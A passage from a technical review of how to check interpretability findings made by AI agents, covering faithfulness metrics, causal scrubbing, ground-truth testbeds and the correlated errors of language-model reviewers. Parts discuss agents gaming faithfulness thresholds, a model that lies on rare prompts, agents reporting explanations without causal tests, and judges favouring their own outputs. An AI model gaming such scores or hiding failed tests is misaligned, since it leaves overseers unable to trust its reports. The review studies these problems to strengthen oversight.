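| Wrong everywhere | 1.6 on 50, 0 on 50 | 0 |

The second circuit explains nothing about a fifth of the prompts. The third never behaves like the model, but its errors partly cancel. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found the same problem in a real circuit, the IOI circuit, which matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. A few prompts had recoveries in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model scores the two names almost equally and the denominator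 is close to zero. The paper recommends reporting the worst case as well as the average. Reporting the share of prompts within a set range, as in the last column, would also help.

### The same circuit under different ablations

Miller and colleagues also varied how they measured the IOI circuit's faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads outside the circuit, which leaves intact some connections that aren't part of it. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, median recovery was well over 100%. This is worrying because this version of the test best matches the original claim.

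Other changes also affected the score. Ablating every token position lowered it, and using activations from another input instead of an average generally lowered it too. Computing the average from more sentences raised it. Sentences that mention the recipient second ("John and Mary … John gave") also scored consistently higher than those that mention the recipient first.

The score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.0/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first.

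Some of these choices have no correct answer because they define what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer built from a known program. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, so the circuit must include it, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, so the circuit can leave it out. Similarly, zero ablation requires the IOI circuit to explain why the model outputs a name at all, while mean ablation only tests how it picks the right one.

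The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared each used a different combination of settings. They list six settings, and even two options for each would give 64 protocols. An agent could run all of them in an afternoon and report the best score. A threshold of 0.8 is meaningless unless someone fixes the ablation, the prompts and the formula before the agent sees any scores.

### Causal scrubbing

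In *Causal Scrubbing*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research proposes a fixed way to make some of these choices. It argues that "this head doesn't matter" usually means that the head's activation carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model would work without the head. Replacing the activation with one from a random input removes that information but still gives later layers the kind of values they normally receive.

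The method also tests claims about what each component in the circuit represents. Suppose a model takes three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. An agent claims that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines their outputs, and C is irrelevant. If this is right, a tester running the model on (5, 6, 7) could replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4) without changing the model's output, because the first number is greater than 3 in both inputs. The tester could also replace C's activation with its activation on any other input.

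Causal scrubbing works backwards from a model's output, replacing many internal activations at once with activations from other inputs, chosen at random from those the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis fully explains the behaviour, performance should stay the same. With real models it usually drops somewhat, so the tester still needs a threshold for an acceptable drop.

A vague hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing easily. For example, "the whole model computes the answer" doesn't allow any activations to be replaced, so performance can't drop. A high score is impressive only if the hypothesis was specific enough to allow many replacements. The method also can't distinguish between hypotheses that group the inputs in the same way. A component might signal "greater than 3" or "3 or less", but both descriptions allow the same replacements. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't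 eliminate every incorrect hypothesis.

### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), replaced the single score with three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs, within a tolerance.
- Independence: after someone removes the circuit, the remaining model's performance should have no statistical relationship with the full model's.
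- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

They applied these tests to six circuits. Researchers had built two of them into small transformers, so their mechanisms were known. The other four continue a repeated sequence (induction), complete the documentation of a Python function (docstring), identify the indirect object of a sentence (IOI), and choose a later year (greater-than).

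| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' minimality result, because Wang and colleagues tested heads rather than connections and looked for a favourable set $K$ for each head.

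The IOI and greater-than circuits did much better on an easier test. Both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This is good evidence that the components matter for the task, which would be enough for some purposes, but it doesn't support the claim that either circuit is the complete mechanism.

An agent could get a bad circuit through the three strict tests by using too few inputs. Each test treats the circuit as ideal unless the data clearly contradict this, so almost any circuit passes when there is too little data. Suppose a circuit beats the model on 30% of inputs and the tolerance allows 40% to 60%. On 10 inputs, it would typically win three times, which could easily happen even if the true rate were 40%. On 1,000 inputs, it would win about 300 times and clearly fail. Shi and colleagues note that they didn't measure how often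 the equivalence and independence tests miss a bad circuit. A standard based on the three tests should therefore set a minimum number of inputs.

### Compact proofs

A compact proof tests an explanation without ablation. Researchers use the explanation to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy, and they credit the explanation if it makes the proof shorter than one that checks every input.

Suppose a small model reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. Checking every input takes $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, runs. Suppose also that an agent explains that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. A proof could check each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers to see whether the larger gets more attention, check that the model copies each number correctly, and calculate how much attention to the other numbers could distort the output. These few thousand checks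 might prove that the model is right on at least 95% of inputs.

A proof's length has to be judged together with its bound, because "the model is right at least 0% of the time" has a very short proof. An explanation has to give a better bound for the same length, or a shorter proof of the same bound. How good the bound must be depends on its use, so this approach doesn't provide a universal threshold either. It is still attractive for work by agents, because the bound covers every input in the stated set and a program can check the proof, so reviewers don't have to trust whoever wrote it.

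A proof must allow for the worst case. If 20 components each shift the logit difference by up to 0.2 in ways the explanation doesn't cover, those shifts may mostly cancel in practice. But the proof has to assume that they all reduce the difference, and a total reduction of 4.0 would eliminate the lead in the earlier example. The 2024 attempt to prove a bound for group-operation networks ran into a related problem, and a large language model would have far more of these unexplained shifts. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is wrong, though a short proof of a tight bound is strong evidence that the explanation captures something real.

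### Four thresholds set in advance

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds before analysing a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters. The model reads sequences of brackets and reports the current bracket, the nesting depth and whether the sequence is still valid. McCann also used Pythia-70m, a small public language model, but mainly to compare the internal coordinates of separately trained copies. The study therefore doesn't show that a language model can meet the four thresholds.

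McCann compared the specification with the model it came from and with four copies trained from different random seeds. The copies shared the first model's input and output weights.

| Measure | Threshold | Original model | Four other copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch in output probabilities (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Three pass, one fails |
| Largest mean squared difference in weights | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
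| Correlation of predicted and measured patching effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured ablation losses | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The original model seems to pass three of the four, but McCann explains that these passes are trivial. The specification was the trained model itself with its parts labeled by role, so the weights matched automatically. The predicted effects matched because the formula for predicting them is mathematically equivalent to measuring them. For the other copies, the last two rows also report the same measurement.

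The plan had named a different method for predicting the patching effects, a quick gradient-based approximation. Its correlations with the measured effects ranged from -0.63 to 0.59 across five training runs. McCann then switched to the method that couldn't fail. The threshold stayed at 0.99 but no longer tested the explanation. McCann also changed the kind of specification, the training penalty and the number of test samples, although the paper calls the change of penalty its only deviation from the plan. All the changes are disclosed, and some had good reasons, but they show that fixing a threshold in advance isn't enough if the measurement can change afterwards.

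McCann's handling of the one substantive failure is a better example of how to use a threshold. The output mismatch was 1.74 times the limit. McCann reported this as a miss and traced most of the mismatch to the depth output. Averaging only the other two outputs would have given about 0.00008, which passes. A less careful researcher, or an agent told to meet the threshold, could have narrowed the claim to those two outputs without saying so.

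The result also shows that a pass or fail verdict doesn't distinguish a bad failure from a lesser one. McCann built a decoy by blurring the model's distinctions between neighbouring depths. Both the decoy and the real model failed the threshold, but on the same set of samples, the decoy's output mismatch was 977 times the real model's.

### Five measures without a pass mark

Barez and colleagues propose reporting five things: whether importance scores match the measured effects of interventions; how much of the behaviour the explanation covers; how stable the result is; whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific; and whether people can use the explanation. Their sufficiency is closest to what Wang and colleagues call faithfulness. They use "completeness" to mean how much of the behaviour is explained, and do not require, as Wang and colleagues do, that the circuit and model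 respond alike to every ablation.

The stability measure would help when protocols vary. One version divides the range of scores across reasonable settings by their average. If a circuit scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 under three kinds of ablation, the result is $(0.9-0.4)/0.7$, or about 0.71, which shows that the 0.9 depends heavily on the kind of ablation. Measuring stability is also useful when several circuits pass. Méloux and colleagues' resampling and Mahale's comparison of search settings both produced different circuits for the same task, so a team should report the alternatives and limit its claim to what they share.

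Barez and colleagues don't set pass marks, and they acknowledge that thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and need calibration. They write that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in behaviour, but they cite no study for this range and don't recommend it as a standard. If most published circuits fall short of 80%, that could mean that 80% is too strict or that those circuits are incomplete.

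### Whether to fix a number

The best reason to set a numerical threshold is that it makes failure hard to reinterpret. Without one, an agent can call a circuit that recovers 60% of a behaviour "the core mechanism" and one that recovers 40% "a key pathway". With a threshold of 80%, neither circuit counts as a complete explanation. The team can still claim that a circuit explains something narrower, such as the behaviour on sentences with one order of names, but it should record the original failure and test the narrower claim with interventions on new prompts.

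The main objection is that agents will optimise whatever number they are scored on. The easiest way to raise faithfulness is to add components, and the whole model always scores 1.0, so the threshold needs a limit on the explanation's size. Within that limit, an agent could still choose heads whose errors cancel. Like Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, which kept rewording an explanation for a slightly better score, it could raise the number without learning anything about the mechanism. Scoring the final explanation on prompts the agent never saw reduces this problem. Reporting recovery for each prompt would expose much of the cancellation.

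A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a high average recovery can hide failures on rare prompts. Suppose a model lies on one prompt in 10,000, using heads that do nothing on the others. A circuit without those heads could recover everything on the other 9,999 prompts and nothing on that one, for an average recovery of 0.9999. It would still pass if the threshold were raised from 0.8 to 0.99. The IOI circuit has a milder version of this problem, since it recovers most of the average logit difference but reproduces few of the model's errors.

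A fixed minimum score is more useful for rejecting claims of completeness than for accepting them, and how high to set it depends on the decision being made. If a team cares about a rare behaviour, it has to score the circuit separately on prompts where that behaviour occurs. Without such prompts, even a score of 0.9999 provides almost no evidence about the behaviour.

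## Tests on models whose mechanisms are known

A faithfulness score compares a circuit with the full model because nobody knows the true circuit. Researchers can get around this by building a known mechanism into a model. A set of such models is a ground-truth testbed, on which a tester can compare an agent's explanation with the right answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests circuit-finding methods on natural models and on one trained to do the IOI task with a known circuit. In the natural models, the researchers could measure only how well circuits of different sizes reproduced the behaviour, but they could check each connection in the model whose circuit they knew.

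### Building in the answer

The most direct way to know a model's mechanism is to write it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs computes the running fraction of the token "x". If $m_i$ is 1 when token $i$ is "x" and 0 otherwise, the output at position $t$ is

$$f_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} m_i$$

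For the input c, x, a, the outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. Tracr turns operations on single tokens, such as computing $m_i$, into MLP layers, and operations that combine positions, such as averaging, into attention heads. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. In this model, 12 of the 14 dimensions hold the input, one holds $m_i$ and one holds the fraction, so anyone can read off the intermediate steps.

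Trained models are much messier than compiled ones, in which most weights are zero and variables never share dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing them into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting model still sorted almost perfectly, but it encoded each number's target position differently. The program no longer described exactly what the model did, which defeats the purpose of compiling it.

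Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained new transformers to follow the circuits of compiled ones. The training has three goals:

- The model gives the right output.
- Patching a component in the circuit has the same effect as in the compiled model.
- Patching a component outside the circuit changes nothing.

Earlier training methods lacked the third goal, and Gupta and colleagues found that components outside the intended circuit affected the output in models trained that way. The weights of their own 86 models look much like those from ordinary training. The intended circuits may still not be exactly right, because components outside them had an effect under zero ablation, though not under mean ablation. Zero ablation is unreliable, so it's hard to know how much this matters.

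*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of over 2,000 functions that an agent can query but not open, such as one that returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. The best agent of the time, which ran on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of them adequately, often because it found the general pattern but missed an exception. One function scores words by their association with road transport. The agent tried "train", got 0.13 compared with 0.98 for "car", and still reported that the function detects ground transportation. FIND can expose this kind of careless labelling, but most of its functions have no components to explain, so it doesn't test claims about mechanisms.

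Other testbeds train a known behaviour, such as a love of cats or a belief in false facts about baking, into an ordinary language model. Auditing benchmarks rely on models like these. The researchers know what they trained the model to do, but not which components do it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives another reason for caution about these testbeds. It compared 33 such models with the originals on the first five tokens of unrelated web text. The differences in activations revealed the topic of the training, and steering with them produced text that resembled the training data. A GPT-5 agent with access to these traces did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the general aim of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

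Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. An agent may therefore do well on this kind of testbed by finding traces of narrow training, which a behaviour learned during ordinary training might not leave.

### HyVE and the running fraction

The largest test of agents on built-in circuits is *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, uses 84 InterpBench models and leaves out IOI because agents may remember it. Khan and colleagues traced each of 163 trained components, about two per circuit, back to the variable it implements in the original program and wrote a short description of its role.

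The agent receives a list of the circuit's components and five example inputs and outputs. It has to describe each component, choose one of five tags for it, and say what task the whole circuit performs. It doesn't have to find the circuit, which is often a large part of the work on a natural model.

Khan and colleagues also built an agent called HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain). HyVE observes a component's activations, states a hypothesis, plans an intervention, and runs it. If the result refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries another, up to three in total. It sees the list of tags only after finishing its experiments, so it can't base its hypotheses on them.

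The InterpBench version of the running-fraction model has a circuit with two components, the MLP layer L0_MLP and the attention head L1H2. HyVE, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, first compared L0_MLP's outputs on different tokens. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the outputs for other tokens, which were 0.04 to 0.07 apart. HyVE hypothesised that L0_MLP detects whether a token is "x".

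To test the hypothesis, HyVE replaced L0_MLP's output at an "x" with its output at another token. If the hypothesis is right, the rest of the model should behave as if the "x" weren't there. For the input c, x, a, the outputs should change from 0, 1/2, 1/3 to 0, 0, 0. HyVE also made the reverse replacement. The normalised effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 presumably means a complete switch. HyVE accepted the hypothesis and tagged the component as an indicator, which matches the program.

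The published description of L1H2 was only partly right. The head does collect L0_MLP's signals from earlier positions and compute the running fraction, but it attends to all of those positions equally. The description wrongly claimed that it attends more to positions with an "x". Some arithmetic would have raised doubts about that claim. On c, x, a, equal attention gives the correct fraction, $(0+1+0)/3 = 1/3$. If the head gave "x" twice as much weight as each of the other tokens, the result would be 1/2, and something later in the model would have to correct it.

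The validation plan for L1H2 couldn't have caught the mistake. The plan was to mean-ablate the head and measure whether the effect depended on the running fraction. That tests whether the head is needed for the task, but a head with unequal attention could be needed too. The plan should also have tested where the head attends.

### Scores on the 84 circuits

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the descriptions and task summaries, and only the lower of the two scores counted. People rated the validation plans for a sample of 17 components.

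| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Description score | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task summaries | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code runs without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Soundness of validation plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent could get most of the tags right without running the model. Three of the tags apply only to MLP layers and two only to attention heads, and the agent has access to each component's type. Of the 163 components, 72 are MLP layers tagged "mapper" (a component that transforms each token separately) and 32 are heads tagged "aggregator". Giving every MLP layer and every head the most common tag for its type would therefore get 104 right, or 64%, which is only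 slightly below Qwen's 67%.

Description scores are more informative, but a partly correct description gets half credit. Gemini's 0.59 could mean that 59% of its descriptions were fully correct and the rest wrong, or that 18% were fully correct and the rest partly correct. Either way, a reader who relied on the descriptions alone would often be misled.

The task summaries are weak evidence of whether an agent understands the mechanism. Many people could guess the running fraction task from its examples without knowing anything about L0_MLP. HyVE's prompt also instructs the agent to trust the examples if they conflict with its account of the components.

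### Where the experiments went wrong

The hypotheses were usually reasonable. One of the researchers rated how well each hypothesis in the 17-component sample followed from the agent's observations. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini each averaged 1.94 out of 2, with one partly supported hypothesis and no unsupported ones. Qwen averaged 1.41 because it often added details it hadn't observed.

The agents had more trouble when they tested their hypotheses. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans more often left part of the hypothesis untested, as the L1H2 plan did. Common errors included mixing up array dimensions, misusing library functions, and losing track of the extra token at the start of each input. HyVE allows up to five attempts per stage, so an experiment can still succeed after a failed run, but GPT-5.4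 ended with more unresolved components than Claude or Gemini.

The two raters' agreement on the sample of plans, corrected for chance, was only 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so their ratings are too rough to establish a precise ranking. The two judge models, one of which was GPT-5.4 itself, scored all the plans and also put GPT-5.4 first.

When HyVE has no accepted hypothesis after three tries, it keeps the latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation. A reader who sees only the final description can't tell that the tests failed. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible for human review.

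Khan and colleagues also tested HyVE without its validation stage. Description scores fell by only 1 to 7 percentage points, so most of the score came from hypotheses that HyVE would have proposed anyway. Validation could still be useful, since its main purpose is to show readers which hypotheses to trust. A tester could measure how well it does this by counting how many of the explanations that passed HyVE's validation were wrong. This is easy on a testbed, but Khan and colleagues don't report the number.

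An agent may not run a causal intervention unless its workflow requires one. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, again running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same information on 31 of the tasks. It ran a causal intervention in 15, relied only on observations in 12, and guessed the task from the examples without loading the model in the other four. Its task summaries were still as accurate as HyVE's, at 77%, so a reviewer who checked only the summaries would have had no reason to suspect that about half of the explanations lacked causal evidence.

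### Ten components in Llama-3-8B

To test whether these results hold in a naturally trained model, Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on Llama-3-8B as it added three numbers (A + B + C). They started from a published circuit and selected ten components. Five are attention heads that carry the three numbers to the final position, where the model produces its answer. One is an MLP layer that helps with the calculation. The outputs of the other four seem to push the model towards the right answer, but ablating any one of these components has almost no effect.

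Three people rated the descriptions, and the majority decided.

| Language model | Description score on the testbed | Correct in Llama | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini and Claude scored almost the same on the testbed, but Gemini got only one component fully right in Llama. It often assumed that a component mattered because its output pointed towards the answer. The testbed rarely penalises this mistake, because InterpBench models are trained so that only the components in the circuit matter, and the agent has to explain only those components. HyVE's standard prompt also states that the listed components are causally relevant. If Khan and colleagues kept that sentence for Llama, it was misleading for four of the ten components.

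Claude's work on the head L16H1 shows why an agent has to ablate heads together when a model has backups. HyVE first hypothesised that L16H1 was a main route for the number C, but ablating it didn't reduce accuracy. HyVE then proposed that the head was a backup, and tested this by ablating it together with the two heads that normally carry C. Accuracy fell well below its level with only those two ablated.

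The comparison covers only ten components in one circuit, so it can't show that Claude is generally better than GPT-5.4 at this work. The reference answers are also less certain than those on the testbed, because Khan and colleagues worked out the roles with their own ablations and patches on 99 sums. An agent that uses the same methods could repeat their mistakes. Still, Gemini's drop is too large to ignore, and on this evidence the testbed score is a poor guide to which agent will do best on a natural model.

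### What a testbed score supports

Lindner and colleagues regard tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar", and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find InterpBench's circuits won't find faithful circuits in large models. Their view has some merit, since a small model with one algorithm should be easier to explain than a model with thousands of overlapping mechanisms. But the testbed itself can cause a method to fail. InterpBench's models have unusually small gradients, which may be why some gradient-based search methods did badly on them. Those methods might work better on natural models.

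Passing InterpBench is weaker evidence than failing it. Its circuits carry out small algorithms such as counting and sorting, and have at most ten components. Models this simple have too few features to need to pack several into the same dimensions, so Gupta and colleagues didn't evaluate SAEs on them. A good score is therefore almost no evidence that an agent can label a Portuguese feature in a frontier model.

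Scores will be even less informative if agents are trained on the testbed. The InterpBench models, their circuits and Khan and colleagues' annotations are public, so future language models may be trained on the answers. An agent could also learn that MLP layers are usually mappers, or that every listed component matters, without memorising any circuit. Developers can cause the same problem by adjusting an agent's prompts until its score improves.

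New test circuits are quick to make. GPT-4 wrote 26 of InterpBench's programs, and training a model to follow one typically took between one and eight hours on a single graphics processor. A tester could make a private set for each evaluation. The set should include redundant components, backups and components with misleading signals, because the agents differed in how well they handled these in Llama.

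Testbeds can also test the acceptance standard. The three hypothesis tests for circuits described earlier accepted both of the built-in circuits they were tried on, which is some evidence that they don't often reject correct explanations. To estimate how often a standard accepts wrong explanations, a tester would also submit some, such as a circuit with a missing component or the claim that L1H2 attends more to "x". HyVE's validation plan for L1H2 would probably accept the wrong claim about attention. A team could discover that on the testbed before using the same kind of test on a model whose mechanism nobody knows.

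An agent's testbed score is at most a reason to test what it reports about a frontier model. If an agent with Claude's scores reports that a head in a frontier model is irrelevant to whether the model lies, the reviewer still has to ablate that head together with the heads likely to take over its role, because most of those scores come from models without such backups. Whether a good enough record could ever certify the agent is a separate question.

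## Review by other language models

The reviewer who runs that ablation could be another language model. Unlike people, model reviewers can keep up with the number of reports agents write. Their approval is weaker evidence if they often accept wrong findings, or if several reviewers accept the same wrong ones.

### Judges, critics, debates and panels

A judge model reads a write-up and scores it against a list of criteria or a reference answer. It usually can't run anything, so it can't tell whether the agent invented its measurements. A reference answer makes the job easier. Khan and colleagues used two judges and kept the lower score. They found that these scores matched human ratings well for component descriptions (0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement) and task summaries (0.86). They considered judges less reliable for validation plans, on which people also agreed less. New findings about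 frontier models are harder to judge because they have no reference answer.

A critic is a language model instructed to refute the finding. It is most useful if it can read the logs and run the code. MechEvalAgent could do both, and Bai and colleagues found that it agreed with human reviewers much less often when it could only read. A critic with access to the weights of the model being studied could also run new interventions.

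In a debate, two models argue for and against the finding in front of a judge, who may be a person. The judge only has to settle the disputed point that decides the argument. If one debater argues that the Portuguese feature responds to accents, the judge can ask for its activation on a Portuguese recipe written without accents. But if neither debater thinks of accents, the question never comes up.

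A panel consists of several models, preferably from different developers, that review the finding separately and vote. Its members can be judges or critics.

Having the agent criticize its own work is a weaker check than any of these. Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, whose developers reported that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated itself.

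### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose agents submit 1,000 findings, of which 400 are true. A reviewer passes 90% of the true findings and 10% of the false ones, so it accepts 360 true findings and 60 false ones. About 14% of the accepted findings are wrong.

Now suppose that a finding must also pass a second reviewer with the same error rates. If the reviewers err independently, both pass a false finding 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they always err on the same findings, the second reviewer changes nothing. In general, if each reviewer passes a share $p$ of false findings and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both pass a false finding with probability

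$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

The table applies this formula, and assumes that the same correlation holds for true findings.

| Reviewers | True findings accepted | False findings accepted | Share of accepted that are wrong | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 360 | 60 | 14% | – |
| Two, correlation 0 | 324 | 6 | 1.8% | 180 |
| Two, correlation 0.56 | 344 | 36 | 9.5% | 79 |
| Two, correlation 1 | 360 | 60 | 14% | 0 |

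At a correlation of 0.56, a value measured for three leading models, the second reviewer removes 24 of the 60 false findings. An independent reviewer would remove 54.

Statisticians summarise this loss as the effective number of reviewers. For $n$ reviewers with an average error correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

This can never exceed $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.56, even a hundred reviewers would provide less independent evidence than two uncorrelated ones.

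### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, when random choice would give 33%. On another leaderboard of 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, when random choice would give about 13%. Models from the same developer shared more errors, and more accurate models did too, even when they came from different developers.

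A language model acting as a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, and marks a right answer as wrong if it would not have found that answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones, so a weak reviewer may reject a strong agent's best work.

Two accurate models agree often just because both are right, so a fair measure of similarity has to subtract that agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used

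$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree, given the probabilities they assign to each answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Across 130 models, $\kappa_p$ rose with accuracy. All nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and the effect remained after they controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and Llama 51%.

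An earlier paper, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), tested the extreme case, in which a model judges its own output. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 favoured their own news summaries. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, and training models to recognise their own text strengthened the preference. On one of two datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reversed their preference when the researchers swapped the labels naming each summary's source. Removing the agent's name from a report is therefore an easy precaution.

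*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that capable models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions that the judge itself had answered wrongly, and reasoning longer before giving a verdict reduced it. But a team reviewing new findings doesn't know which ones its judge would have got wrong.

Studies with newer models still find strongly correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three count as about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested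 nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

These correlations may be too high, because they depend on the labels the researchers treated as correct. When a label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly are marked wrong together. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and two judges each independently make mistakes on 4% of the items. Each would appear about 92% accurate, and their errors would appear to correlate at 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that added label noise made little difference, but they tested this on much weaker judges, whose own errors would hide the effect. Kohli's labels came from the majority of 100 people, and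 he deliberately included many sentences on which those people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

None of these tasks involved judging an experiment. In the closest case from interpretability, Claude was the agent and GPT-5 was the judge, and both could recall parts of the published IOI circuit. This shows that an agent and its judge can share knowledge, but not how often they would accept the same wrong finding.

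### When the whole body of research shares an error

Correlated errors matter even more when a team combines many findings into one conclusion. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which agents do most of the research on whether the next model is safe. They argue that the resulting safety assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

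One argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. According to this argument, training agents on human approval removes the errors that people notice but leaves the ones they miss. Agents with the same weights, training data and methods then repeat those errors in many papers. The volume of research makes the errors harder to spot, because reviewers have less time for each paper and there are more hidden dependencies between papers.

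Suppose ten findings all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is one in ten. In interpretability, the shared assumption might be that one SAE captures everything relevant in the model's activations. Each finding could pass review, and confidence in the model's safety would still be far too high.

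Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate solves this problem. Debate breaks a claim into parts for a judge to settle, but some parts will still require difficult judgements. Existing methods also have no good way to recombine parts whose uncertainties are correlated.

Human researchers share methods and biases too, and science has made progress anyway. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but they argue that science progressed because later work exposed earlier mistakes. A developer that trusts a wrong safety assessment may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. This argument is convincing for claims about whole models, but much less so for feature labels, because a team can test a label again and loses little if it was wrong.

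Another reply is that companies will put a lot of effort into finding reliable ways to check AI work, because their businesses need them. They probably will, but these methods may arrive after developers have started relying on automated safety research, and may not cover the hardest judgements in that research.

The paper also doesn't measure how strongly agents' research errors are correlated, or compare them with those of human researchers. The studies of judges make a strong correlation plausible, but they used short questions with fixed answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest investigating this by having a red team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, while another team uses agents to try to catch them.

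### Planting errors to test reviewers

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on copies of 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers with 357 planted errors. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and affected citations, numbers, mathematics or general consistency. When the prompt only asked for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Detailed instructions on what to check raised Gemini's rate to 37.3%. A team that calls its findings "reviewed by a language model" therefore tells readers very little unless it also names the model and the prompt.

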